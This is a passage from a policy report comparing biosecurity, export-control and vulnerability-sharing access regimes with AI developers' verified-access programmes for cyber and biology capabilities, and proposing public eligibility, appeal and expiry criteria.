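In nucleic acid synthesis, the applicant is any customer who places an order, and the seller decides whether to fill it. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, issued by the White House science office (OSTP) in April 2024, encouraged sellers to screen in a way that others could verify. According to the forum summary *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, sellers attest that they check both customers and sequences, report suspicious orders to the FBI, keep records and protect their information. The two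 checks assess different things, since an unusual customer does not make a harmless sequence dangerous, and an order for part of a dangerous virus may be normal for a vaccine laboratory.

The framework is enforced mainly through research funding. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal funding for life sciences were to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Buyers of benchtop machines can make sequences without placing further orders, so manufacturers were to build sequence checks into the machines, as the Center for Health Security explains.

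The framework's status has been uncertain since 5 May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it within 90 days. In early September 2026, ASPR was still saying on its website that a new version would appear once available. Legis1 reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, could not establish in July whether there was a replacement. A further step under the old framework was scheduled for 13 October 2026, once a group of agencies had assessed which sequences should count as concerning, but it is unclear whether anyone will carry it out.

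*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from voluntary guidance in 2010, which the industry turned into its own standards, through a revision in 2023, to the funding condition that the 2025 order put in doubt. A rule that exists mainly as a condition of federal grants can change with the administration, though suppliers can continue screening under the industry standards.

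Even a settled framework of this kind would leave out buyers who don't use federal money. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from a group that wants stronger rules, asks Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded work. In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Their main argument is that careful screening costs money and loses some orders, which puts a careful seller at a disadvantage if a competitor can lawfully skip it.

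### Early notice of software flaws

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) is the closest of the four to AI access for security work, because a private company gives sensitive information to defenders. Microsoft publishes security updates on a fixed Tuesday each month. Attackers can compare the updated software with the old version, find the flaw and attack customers who have not yet installed the update. Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the programme, explains that Microsoft started MAPP in 2008 so that security firms could have their protections ready in time. Membership is free.

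Applicants must sell security products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, build those protections themselves and show that they can keep Microsoft's data secret. They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and disclose any duty to report flaws to others. Microsoft excludes firms that make or sell attack tools, such as penetration-testing tools. An AI developer could hardly copy that rule, because penetration testers are among the intended users of its restricted models.

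Members in the lowest tier receive guidance six hours before the monthly updates, those in the next tier receive it 24 hours before, and experienced partners receive it five days before. A fourth, invitation-only tier helps Microsoft test its guidance. Short notice limits the damage from a leak, because stolen details are much less useful once customers have installed the updates. Members must send feedback 10 days after the updates and, after 30 days, report which flaws they have built protections for. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't meet its requirements.

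Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* calls its requirements "objective, measurable" but also reserves Microsoft's right to decide on membership at its "sole discretion", so an applicant who meets every published condition still cannot be sure of admission. It is also unclear which tier a new partner would join. A table in Microsoft's answers to common questions puts all new partners in the six-hour tier, while the text below it puts most of them in the 24-hour tier.

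The programme had a serious leak in March 2012. Two days after Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows, code that exploited the flaw to crash computers was publicly available. The code had reached a Chinese-language forum (Burt, 2012, *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*). Microsoft acknowledged that details of the code appeared to match information it had shared with MAPP members (Wee, 2012, *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*).

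On 3 May Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies. Wee (2012) said in *MAPP Update* that the firm had broken its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had strengthened its controls. The expulsion came about seven weeks after the code became public, although Microsoft knew exactly which companies had received the information. The non-disclosure agreement gave Microsoft grounds to remove the firm, but could not make the code secret again.

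Microsoft suspected that another leak preceded the 2021 break-ins at tens of thousands of organisations through its Exchange mail software, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). FDD is a Washington research institute that wants more American companies to exclude Chinese firms from such programmes.

In 2025 the suspicion concerned flaws in SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents. Microsoft told members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July. Satter reported in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that some experts concluded a member had probably misused the information. FDD argues that Microsoft's response appears to confirm this, but Microsoft declined to discuss its investigation. The dates suggest misuse, though the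 attackers may have found the flaws themselves.

Microsoft responded in July by restricting members in countries, such as China, that require companies to report flaws to their governments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These members can now join only the six-hour tier and don't receive sample code that triggers a flaw. The rule addresses a weakness in non-disclosure agreements, since a firm that means to keep its promise may still come under legal pressure to break it.

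The rule also treats very different companies alike. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) quotes experts who say that Chinese security firms differ in how willing they are to help with offensive hacking. One of them, Mei Danowski, thought it reasonable for Microsoft to choose two long-established Chinese firms if they were not on a sanctions list. Judging each firm by its conduct would be fairer, but Microsoft may have no way to find out about the secret work this would require it to assess. It compromised by keeping these members in the programme but reducing what they receive.

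### The four regimes compared

| | Select agents | Exports | Synthetic DNA | Microsoft's programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Laboratory, and each person with access | Exporter, or employer of a foreign national | Customer placing an order | Security firm |
| What they must show | Suitable site, specific agents and work, clean records check | Recipient and end use | Legitimate identity and need; the seller also checks the sequence | Defensive products, secrecy, no attack tools |
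| Who decides | Health and agriculture departments, after an FBI check | Commerce Department with other departments | Seller | Microsoft |
| Time to a decision | From under a year to about five years in recent cases | 90 days, not counting some steps | Up to the seller | No published deadline |
| Length of approval | Up to three years | Generally four years | One order | While the firm meets its duties |
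| What follows | Inspections, incident reports, permission for changes | Record-keeping, possible visits to the recipient | Records, reports of suspicious orders | Reports after 10 and 30 days |
| Main problems | Long waits and paperwork | Listed firms using affiliates; an early cyber rule that was too broad | Buyers outside federal funding; framework awaiting replacement | Leaks that are hard to trace; one company's discretion |

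### What carries over to AI access

Published eligibility rules are worth copying if they determine the result. The law lists the facts that disqualify a scientist in an FBI check, so a scientist can usually predict the outcome and can appeal a mistake. Microsoft gives applicants a list of conditions but does not assure them that meeting the conditions is enough. An AI developer may need to keep secret some of the signs of misuse it looks for, because attackers would avoid them, but it has much less reason to conceal what kind of work qualifies or which documents it accepts.

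The select agent rules are right to vet both the person and the place, because either can be a security risk even when the other is sound. For hosted AI models, the equivalent of the laboratory is the organisation's account, its computers and its control over who logs in. A named administrator could do some of the responsible official's work, such as removing access for colleagues who leave. Contractors who share an approved team's systems but have no approval of their own are comparable to the cleaners who must be escorted under the rules.

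Only the pathogen and export regimes have someone other than the supplier decide who gets access. A DNA company that refuses an order loses the sale, so it has a reason to be lenient. Microsoft charges nothing for MAPP, but its decisions still affect which security firms can offer protection on the day of an update. Having an outsider decide removes these incentives but creates other problems, mainly delay. Some laboratories have waited years, but a security tester cannot wait that long when open models may match the restricted capability within months.

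AI approvals also need a different renewal schedule. A three-year approval suits a laboratory that keeps working with the same organism, but it would outlast several generations of AI models. A developer would do better to review the capability whenever it releases a stronger model, and to renew a user's approval when the user's work, ownership or staff changes. Otherwise, approval for one model can carry over to a much more dangerous successor.

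Physical inspection is difficult to extend to AI. The select agent programme carries out nearly one inspection a year per registered organisation, which is feasible with 230 organisations. OpenAI has said that it is admitting thousands of individual defenders, many of whom may have nothing to inspect but a laptop. But the developer of a hosted model can record every request and answer, a record that laboratory inspectors lack. An inspector could pick a few logged attacks and ask the tester to show the system owner's written permission for each.

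A developer's log shows that a model wrote a piece of working exploit code, but once a user has saved the code, the log doesn't show who has it or what they do with it. A laboratory can compare the vials in its freezer with its inventory, and a machine has a serial number, but code can be copied without anything going missing. A laboratory that gives up its registration must prove that it has destroyed or transferred every agent it held, and no AI user could prove the same about copied text.

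Location is also less useful for controlling access to AI models. An export officer can visit the factory that received a machine, but a user of a hosted model can work from anywhere or lend a login to someone in another country. Deemed-export rules were an early attempt to control knowledge that can move without a shipment, and they rely on nationality because people are easier to identify than ideas are to track. Unlike the export officer or Microsoft, an AI developer can stop the supply at once. If a login appears in two countries within an hour, the developer can block it before the user obtains anything more.

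## What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of applicants

Anthropic and OpenAI vet both the applicant and the account the applicant will use, much as the select agent programme vets both the scientist and the laboratory. Both companies publish much of what they ask for, but they revise it often. The rules for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program carry a notice dated 6 October 2026, and the company has edited them since. The first October version covered models up to Mythos 5.1, and the current one also covers Mythos 5.2. OpenAI last revised its rules for Daybreak in November 2026. Applicants may want to keep a copy of the rules they agreed to, which Anthropic offers as a PDF.

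### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic divides its programme by the kind of security work an applicant does:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
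| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Account | Any paid plan, or the API | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target decision time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, election interference, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. The ban on denial-of-service attacks seems to rule out authorised stress tests too. Safeguards for other fields, such as biology, also stay on.

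To qualify for Specialized Access, a power company has to show that it has permission to test power grid systems and describe the work it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough. This condition is sensible because it makes the applicant show that it needs the extra capability. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government, but does not explain what the government checks or whether the government can veto an applicant.

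If an organisation asks for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic gives it the lower tier while it reviews the rest of the application. A hospital's security team could therefore start analysing malware within days, even if approval for its penetration testers takes a month.

Anthropic enforces the user limits strictly for API customers. Every administrator counts towards the limit, and if an organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. In the two upper tiers, an organisation can add only people from the team it named in its application. On a Team plan, by contrast, every user gets Defense Access, including staff who do no security work.

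### The evidence Anthropic accepts

An individual must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must apply through an owner or administrator of its account and give its legal name, address and business registration number. Applicants for Defense Access also describe their security work, but Anthropic does not ask them for professional certificates.

Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access for more, depending on what kind of organisation they are:

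| Applicant | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A company's own red team | Proof of a security programme, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty programme at least 12 months old; the team's name, leader and size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; and proof of skill, such as certifications, published work or a redacted test report |
| A security or penetration testing firm | One of: authority to assign CVE numbers, which identify publicly known software flaws; full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams; recent credit for finding a numbered flaw; or a testing accreditation |
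| A smaller firm without any of those | All of: business registration at least a year old; public information about its testing services; two testers with certifications in offensive security; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
| A government red team | The same as a company's own team, without the proof of a security programme |

Critical infrastructure operators must also provide their listing in a sector registry. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

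Applicants can predict the result fairly well from the list, although Anthropic does not promise to approve everyone who has the right documents. Most of the evidence shows skill rather than honesty. The confirmation that someone approves each test addresses authorisation more directly, but it covers future tests in general, and Anthropic does not ask applicants for the system owner's permission before each one.

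The rules are also uneven for people who work alone. An independent bug bounty hunter cannot apply for Red Team Access, however experienced. If the same person did the same work through a one-person company, the company might qualify under the published conditions, provided it had a recent credit in its own name for finding a flaw. The difference may be deliberate, since Anthropic can hold a company to the security controls below more easily than it can a person working from home.

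### Security controls, records and clients

Anthropic also sets security conditions for the account, because an attacker with a stolen login can do everything the approved user can. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that its staff use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and that it replaces its API keys, the codes that let programs use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second proof of identity must be one that a fake login page cannot capture, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys.

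Red Team applicants must already meet the stricter standard for logging in. They must also use company accounts and devices under the organisation's control, limit outgoing network traffic and carry out background checks. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on, which lets an organisation manage all staff logins in one place, and managed devices with malware protection.

Applicants vouch for most of these controls themselves. Anthropic's software enforces some of them by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements. The rules on API keys are inconsistent for the two upper tiers, because applicants attest that they replace their keys every seven days, but the set-up instructions for the same tiers are to turn API keys off.

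Anthropic also requires data retention so that it can investigate misuse. The programme's rules do not specify a retention period, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 30 days as the default for Mythos models. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic is developing a system that would run automated checks on data the customer stores, so Anthropic would not need to keep a copy.

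Approval covers only an organisation's work on its own code, products and systems, and independent bug bounty research. A penetration testing firm therefore needs a second approval to use Claude for clients. It can apply to offer a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and clients receive only the finished work. The firm must explain how the service runs, name a security contact and have a company officer sign off. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week.

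Firms can also apply to build a defensive product on Claude, as long as customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, probably because it would then know who sells the product but not who is using the model.

An unsuccessful applicant can reapply after seven days. This lets applicants quickly fix a missing certificate or a broken link, but it helps less if they don't know why Anthropic refused them. After approval, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Microsoft's clause is broader because it also covers admission and does not require a violation. But Anthropic alone judges whether a violation has occurred, and it does not commit to giving notice or hearing the user's side first.

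### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most security teams, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking fixes. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, red teaming and writing exploits. Only organisations can apply for Red, though OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals.

Blue approval reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but only Red approval does so for OpenAI's most capable general models, Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. Even with Red approval, an organisation needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model. Anthropic, by contrast, includes its new models in all three of its tiers.

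OpenAI's approach is better at preventing an old approval from carrying over to a more dangerous model, but it makes Blue users choose between looser safeguards and the strongest model. Anthropic could get much the same protection by tightening a tier's safeguards on a new model, though its rules do not require it to review users again when it releases one.

Individuals who want Blue must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI does not explain why a paid plan is required. They must also register a physical security key and turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Applicants can start the identity check only after meeting these requirements.

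The key is a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy to another device. When a user registers a key, it sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI checks. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. Requiring a physical key makes it much harder for a thief to take over an approved account remotely, but OpenAI warns that users who lose every sign-in method and recovery key may lose their accounts permanently.

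Organisations follow a different route, set out in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. An organisation fills in a form, and the verification company Persona then carries out a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI then runs its own "eligibility and suitability" checks, which it does not describe. Red organisations must enforce single sign-on. By default, programs can use GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the organisation has listed in advance.

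OpenAI says it weighs an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor resembles criticality in the differential access framework and should favour the maintainer of a widely used program over a firm that protects only itself. But OpenAI does not explain how it weighs these factors or which documents would support a claim, so an applicant can predict its decision much less well than under Anthropic's rules.

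OpenAI also states that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access. It could still give some weight to a large contract, because none of the four factors is defined precisely enough to exclude this. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to ask for subsidised use, but does not guarantee them access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a comparable fund of $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers.

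Daybreak users may not use it to serve customers, whether by reselling access or by building it into a product. OpenAI lets users test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, which describes most of what a penetration testing firm does. But its instructions for organisations also exclude "externally offered security services", so a firm that tests clients' systems for a fee should probably apply to a separate scheme, the *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, which covers managed services and products. OpenAI contacts firms whose plans are "a good fit" but does not define a good fit.

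### The two sets of rules compared

| Item | Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI, Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the rules | 6 October 2026, edited since | November 2026 |
| Open to individuals | Defense only | Blue only, with past exceptions for Red |
| Identity check | Photo ID, possibly a selfie; registration details for organisations | Identity check for individuals; business check for organisations |
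| Professional evidence | Published list for Red Team Access | Information on request; no list of accepted documents |
| Security for the basic tier | Multi-factor authentication, keys replaced weekly; stricter from 15 December | Hardware key and no passwords for individuals |
| Security for advanced work | Background checks, controlled devices and network limits | Single sign-on; listed network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
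| User limit | None for Defense, 75 for Red Team, 25 for Specialized | No published number |
| Payment | Paid plan, API billing or linked cloud account | Paid plan for individuals; a purchase alone does not guarantee access |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Daybreak approval does not include an exemption |
| Serving customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Banned, except through the partner programme |
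| Target decision time | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized | None published |
| After a refusal | Reapply after seven days | Try again if the verification process offers it |
| US government role | Joint review for Specialized Access | None stated |
| Withdrawal | At Anthropic's sole discretion if it sees a violation | Individuals can lose access if their account security lapses |

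Anthropic states more clearly who qualifies for advanced work, while OpenAI has stricter rules for how an individual logs in. A developer could adopt both companies' rules.

### Project Glasswing's selection aim

Anthropic has said much less about how it chose the members of Project Glasswing. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join the roughly 50 already using Mythos Preview. The new group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, many of which maintain code that others rely on.

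Anthropic said it aimed to choose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The aim makes sense on safety grounds, but it would be difficult to use as an admission rule. Anthropic did not say how it counts the people affected, and since the estimate covers only "most" partners, some organisations got in below that figure. It is also unclear how Anthropic would compare an outage that inconveniences 100 million people with an attack on a regional hospital that kills a few.

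The new members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the company did not list. It did not name the organisations either, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. CyberScoop's sources said the new members included Rubrik and Netskope, the latter being one of the security companies missing from the list of launch partners in April. Without the full list of new members or a method of counting, outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic followed its own aim.

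### Access for biology

Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict biology work, where dangerous and useful requests can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the organism they want to protect people from. Anthropic blocks most professional biology work on Fable 5 because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

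OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out fairly detailed conditions for loosening the safeguards on the company's general models. Only organisations can apply. The person applying must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit its mission. Permitted work includes vaccine development, genomics and public health.

OpenAI's terms also address misuse by insiders, with questions about channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access and a named person who watches for insider threats. An approved organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. It must also cover third-party claims if someone uses its access in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that the law forbids from agreeing to this.

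OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion to protect the security of "the Services or its business". This power is broader than Anthropic's in the Cyber Verification Program because it does not require a violation and covers OpenAI's business as well as safety.

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised family of models for life sciences, has two access tiers. *Discovery* covers everyday scientific work under stricter monitoring, and *Research* gives access to more capable models after a further review. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that organisations apply under a business agreement, while the head of a laboratory at an American university can apply through an academic plan. A subscription does not give automatic access. Groups working on defences against biological threats can also request free access through OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*.

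Anthropic's rules for biologists are harder to find. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic said that it was working with the US government on an access programme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. It now directs biologists to a Life Sciences Verification Program, but neither that announcement nor its product page for Mythos 5.2 explains what applicants must prove, or whether a university post or an approved laboratory would be enough.

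### Google's Fairwind Program

Google had not published any selection criteria for its restricted model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, when it announced it in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Google published some criteria on 2 September with the Fairwind Program, which gives access to a newer model. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists three priority groups: governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that make widely used technology. Google already had more than 650 partners at the launch.

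Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lets partners use the model for tasks such as authorised attack simulation and malware analysis, for defence or academic research. Only internal security teams may use it, under strong login rules. The organisation must track their use and may not resell access. Google also examines an applicant's security history and ethical record.

Google's conditions for admission are much vaguer. It promises to respond to eligible partners who "meet our criteria", but it does not state those criteria in full or say what would count against an applicant. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs those that are not yet Cloud customers to sign-up instructions.

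### What the rules leave out

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish approval rates in any of these rules. Google gives its number of partners and Anthropic gave the size of Glasswing, but neither says how many organisations it turned away. The select agent programme reports its refusals every year. Without similar figures from the companies, outsiders cannot tell whether small firms or foreign applicants are turned away more often.

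Applicants may also not learn why they were refused. Anthropic emails them a decision or a request for more information but does not promise an explanation. OpenAI's support staff cannot give details of the checks behind a failed verification. OpenAI also says that Daybreak is unavailable in some regions but does not name them, although a list would hardly help an attacker. An applicant may therefore buy a security key and still be ineligible.

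None of the companies offers an independent appeal. Applicants can apply again, but the same company decides. OpenAI recently corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and told those users to apply again under its current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI may have had good reason to check these users again, but they had nobody else to appeal to if its second decision was wrong.

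The rules do not set a fixed length for an approval either. They include several dates, but no restriction ends on any of them. Anthropic's security requirements tighten on 15 December, and on 1 February 2027 OpenAI will retire the API version of GPT-5.5-Cyber and move its users to newer restricted models.

Anthropic has come closest to setting a condition for ending its restrictions. In June it said it would release Mythos-level capabilities generally once it had strong enough safeguards, but it did not say what test those safeguards would have to pass. OpenAI says it is working to loosen Astra's safeguards for Blue users but gives neither a date nor a condition. A Blue user who wants to analyse malware with Astra therefore cannot tell whether to wait or apply for Red.

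## Writing public access criteria

Applicants should be able to tell from a developer's published rules whether they qualify, what to send and what to do after a refusal. Anthropic's rules for security testers cover the first two points fairly well, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers an independent appeal. A complete set of criteria would have 14 items:

| Item | Text for the developer to fill in | Risk it lowers |
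|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability and evidence | "We restrict [capability] of [model]. In [test] on [date], it achieved [result]. The best unrestricted tool achieved [result]." | Restricting what attackers already have |
| 2. Applicants and purposes | "[People and organisations] in [countries] may apply for [kinds of work]." | Access without a legitimate need |
| 3. Proof | "Show [fact] with [document] or [alternative]." | Impostors; refusal of capable people who lack certificates |
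| 4. Security controls | "You need [controls] before access starts. We check them by [method]." | Stolen accounts |
| 5. Permitted use | "You may work on [systems], with [permission], until [date]." | Attacks by approved users |
| 6. Retention and privacy | "We keep [data] for [days]. [Staff] may read it if [event]." | Untraceable misuse; leaks of customers' data |
| 7. Price and plan | "Access costs [price] on [plans] because [reason]. Payment does not affect our decision." | Payment standing in for trustworthiness |
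| 8. Who decides | "[Team] decides. Its members have these interests: [list]." | Favouritism |
| 9. Deadline | "We decide within [days]. If we are late, [consequence]." | Defenders waiting during an attack |
| 10. Written reasons | "If we refuse, we name the item you did not meet and the evidence that could change our decision." | Repeated mistakes; hidden bias |
| 11. Appeal | "[Person outside sales and the first review] decides within [days]." | Wrongful refusals |
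| 12. Withdrawal and expiry | "Approval lasts [months]. We withdraw it for [list] and suspend it without notice only for [list]." | Continuing misuse; arbitrary loss of access |
| 13. Statistics | "Every [quarter] we publish [figures]." | Errors and bias that outsiders cannot see |
| 14. End condition | "We lift this restriction or justify it afresh when [event] happens, and by [date] at the latest." | A restriction that outlasts its reason |

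If the developer cannot name a risk that a condition lowers, it should either delete the condition or list it under price.

Developers tend to specify who can apply and neglect what happens after access is granted. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no figures on use or results. Most of these programmes give out free seats or credits and do not restrict a dangerous capability, so they are only indirect evidence about safety restrictions.

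### Capability, applicants and permitted use

The evidence under item 1 should show what each level of access changes. Anthropic published such a test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multi-stage hacking challenges five times each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards for users without approval blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

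This is good evidence that the two tiers differ in substance. It doesn't show whether an attacker could get the same help from a free model, so the developer also needs to report how the best unrestricted tool does on the same challenges.

The developer should also define the restricted capability narrowly. A restriction on all of biology would be much easier to write, but it would block students and vaccine laboratories. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biology requests a model refuses, recommends that models refuse one class of dangerous content to everyone except researchers testing the filtering. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get a second class, and anyone could get the content the benchmark permits. Material on the most dangerous select agents could stay restricted even for verified scientists.

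For item 5, OpenAI has a useful definition of abuse, which includes dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization". A tester who has permission to attack a company's website but also attacks its payroll system would break this rule. To apply it, the developer must know what the owner authorised, so the approval should name the systems and dates. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the differential access framework, suggests access could also end when a particular job is done, such as finding and repairing the flaws in one piece of software.

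### Proof for people without certificates or employers

For item 3, the developer should decide which facts it needs to establish and accept more than one way to prove each of them:

| Fact | Usual proof | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo ID and a live selfie | A check in person by a local partner organisation |
| Skill | Security testing certificate | Credit for finding a published flaw, accepted repairs to open-source software, or a supervised test |
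| Permission | Contract with the system's owner | Public bug bounty rules that cover the system |
| Accountability | Employer | A sponsor who knows the applicant's work and agrees to report problems |

Alternatives to the usual proof should be about as hard to fake. An impostor could get a letter from a friend much more easily than a published credit for finding a software flaw. Toh and Jain want every use of a frontier system to be traceable to an accountable party. That party is often an employer, but it could also be a person with a verified identity and a sponsor. Sponsors tend to favour people with good connections, so sponsorship should never be the only alternative.

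### Security, records and price

Security conditions should be specific enough that applicants don't waste money. For example, OpenAI names two models of hardware security key that do not qualify for individual access, which could save an applicant from buying the wrong one. The developer should also state which controls it checks and which it takes on trust, because an unchecked control lowers the risk much less than a checked one.

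Keeping prompts and outputs lets the developer investigate misuse, but the records could be stolen. A penetration tester's records can describe flaws that the system's owner has not fixed yet, so a thief could learn how to break into many companies. The developer should therefore keep the records for a short, stated period, log every time its staff open them, and tell customers whether it trains models on them.

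Price needs its own item in the criteria because readers can easily mistake sales conditions for safety conditions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI". These institutions request an application from their account representative, and OpenAI also considers their biosafety and security controls. A service agreement may lower risk because OpenAI can hold the institution to its terms. If that is why OpenAI requires one, it could offer the relevant terms to institutions that buy nothing else.

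### Decisions, reasons and appeals

The people who decide who gets access should not earn more when they admit a large customer. *Asymmetry by Design* allows for a third party to manage the decision instead of the developer. That would remove the sales incentive, unless the developer chose and paid the third party on terms that reward leniency. Whoever decides should also disclose other interests, such as an investment in an applicant or its competitor.

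If the developer misses a deadline for deciding on an application, it could pass the application to a senior reviewer and give the applicant access to any lower tier for which they already qualify. It should not approve overdue applications automatically, because attackers could then flood the queue and wait. An organisation under attack needs a faster route, ideally with a decision within hours.

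Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* sets out a good standard for written reasons. When an AI developer disagrees with a government decision about its models, the government should explain the evidence, the reasoning and the standard it applied, leave out only narrowly defined national security details, and say how the restriction could be lifted. An applicant who is refused access needs much the same from a developer. If the developer must withhold part of its reasons, the person who hears the appeal should still see the whole file.

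An appeal also needs to reach someone who can change the result. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports losing access in August after more than a month of approved use. The user says support staff confirmed a technical fault and told them to reapply. The new check found the user ineligible, and support said it could not change the result. Two others in the thread describe similar problems.

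These are unverified accounts from a few users, and the second result may have been correct. But OpenAI has acknowledged such a fault, and the user could not tell which result was wrong. When a developer causes the error, it should normally restore the earlier access while it rechecks, unless it has a specific reason to suspect the user.

Some programmes rule out appeals in advance. Decisions in Anthropic's AI for Science programme, for example, are "final and binding". This is reasonable for a programme that awards free credits to the highest-scoring applicants, because some applicants must be turned down. It would be a poor rule for restricted access, where approving one applicant need not mean rejecting another.

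For item 12, the developer should suspend access without notice only for urgent reasons, such as signs of an attack in progress or a stolen account. If a certificate has expired, the developer can warn the user and allow a few weeks to renew it. Setting an expiry date on approvals also makes the developer review users who never trigger an alarm. Lavinda's data list approvals of 365 days in Anthropic's programme for life scientists, and about 182 days for high-risk work.

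### Why most refusals could be mistakes

No developer publishes the error rates of its checks, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 1% of them are malicious. The check rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the rest:

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Admitted | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Refused | 90 | 495 | 585 |

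Legitimate applicants account for 495 of the 585 refusals, or about 85%. The check is fairly accurate, but there are 99 legitimate applicants for every malicious one, so even a low error rate produces hundreds of mistaken refusals. The share of refusals that are mistaken depends on the share of applicants who are malicious. If 10% of applicants were malicious, the same check would refuse 900 malicious applicants and 450 legitimate ones, so only a third of refusals would be mistakes.

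In the first case, a refused applicant has about a 15% chance of being malicious. That justifies a closer look, but it is far too low to justify treating the person as an attacker, for example by warning other developers about them by name.

On these numbers, an appeal is worth offering, provided that it adds information. Suppose all 585 refused applicants appeal and the reviewer repeats the same check, with errors independent of the first. The reviewer would admit about 470 legitimate applicants but also nine malicious ones, nearly doubling the number of malicious users. A reviewer who looks at the disputed item and asks for new evidence might reverse 80% of the wrong refusals and 2% of the right ones, which would admit 396 legitimate applicants and about two malicious ones.

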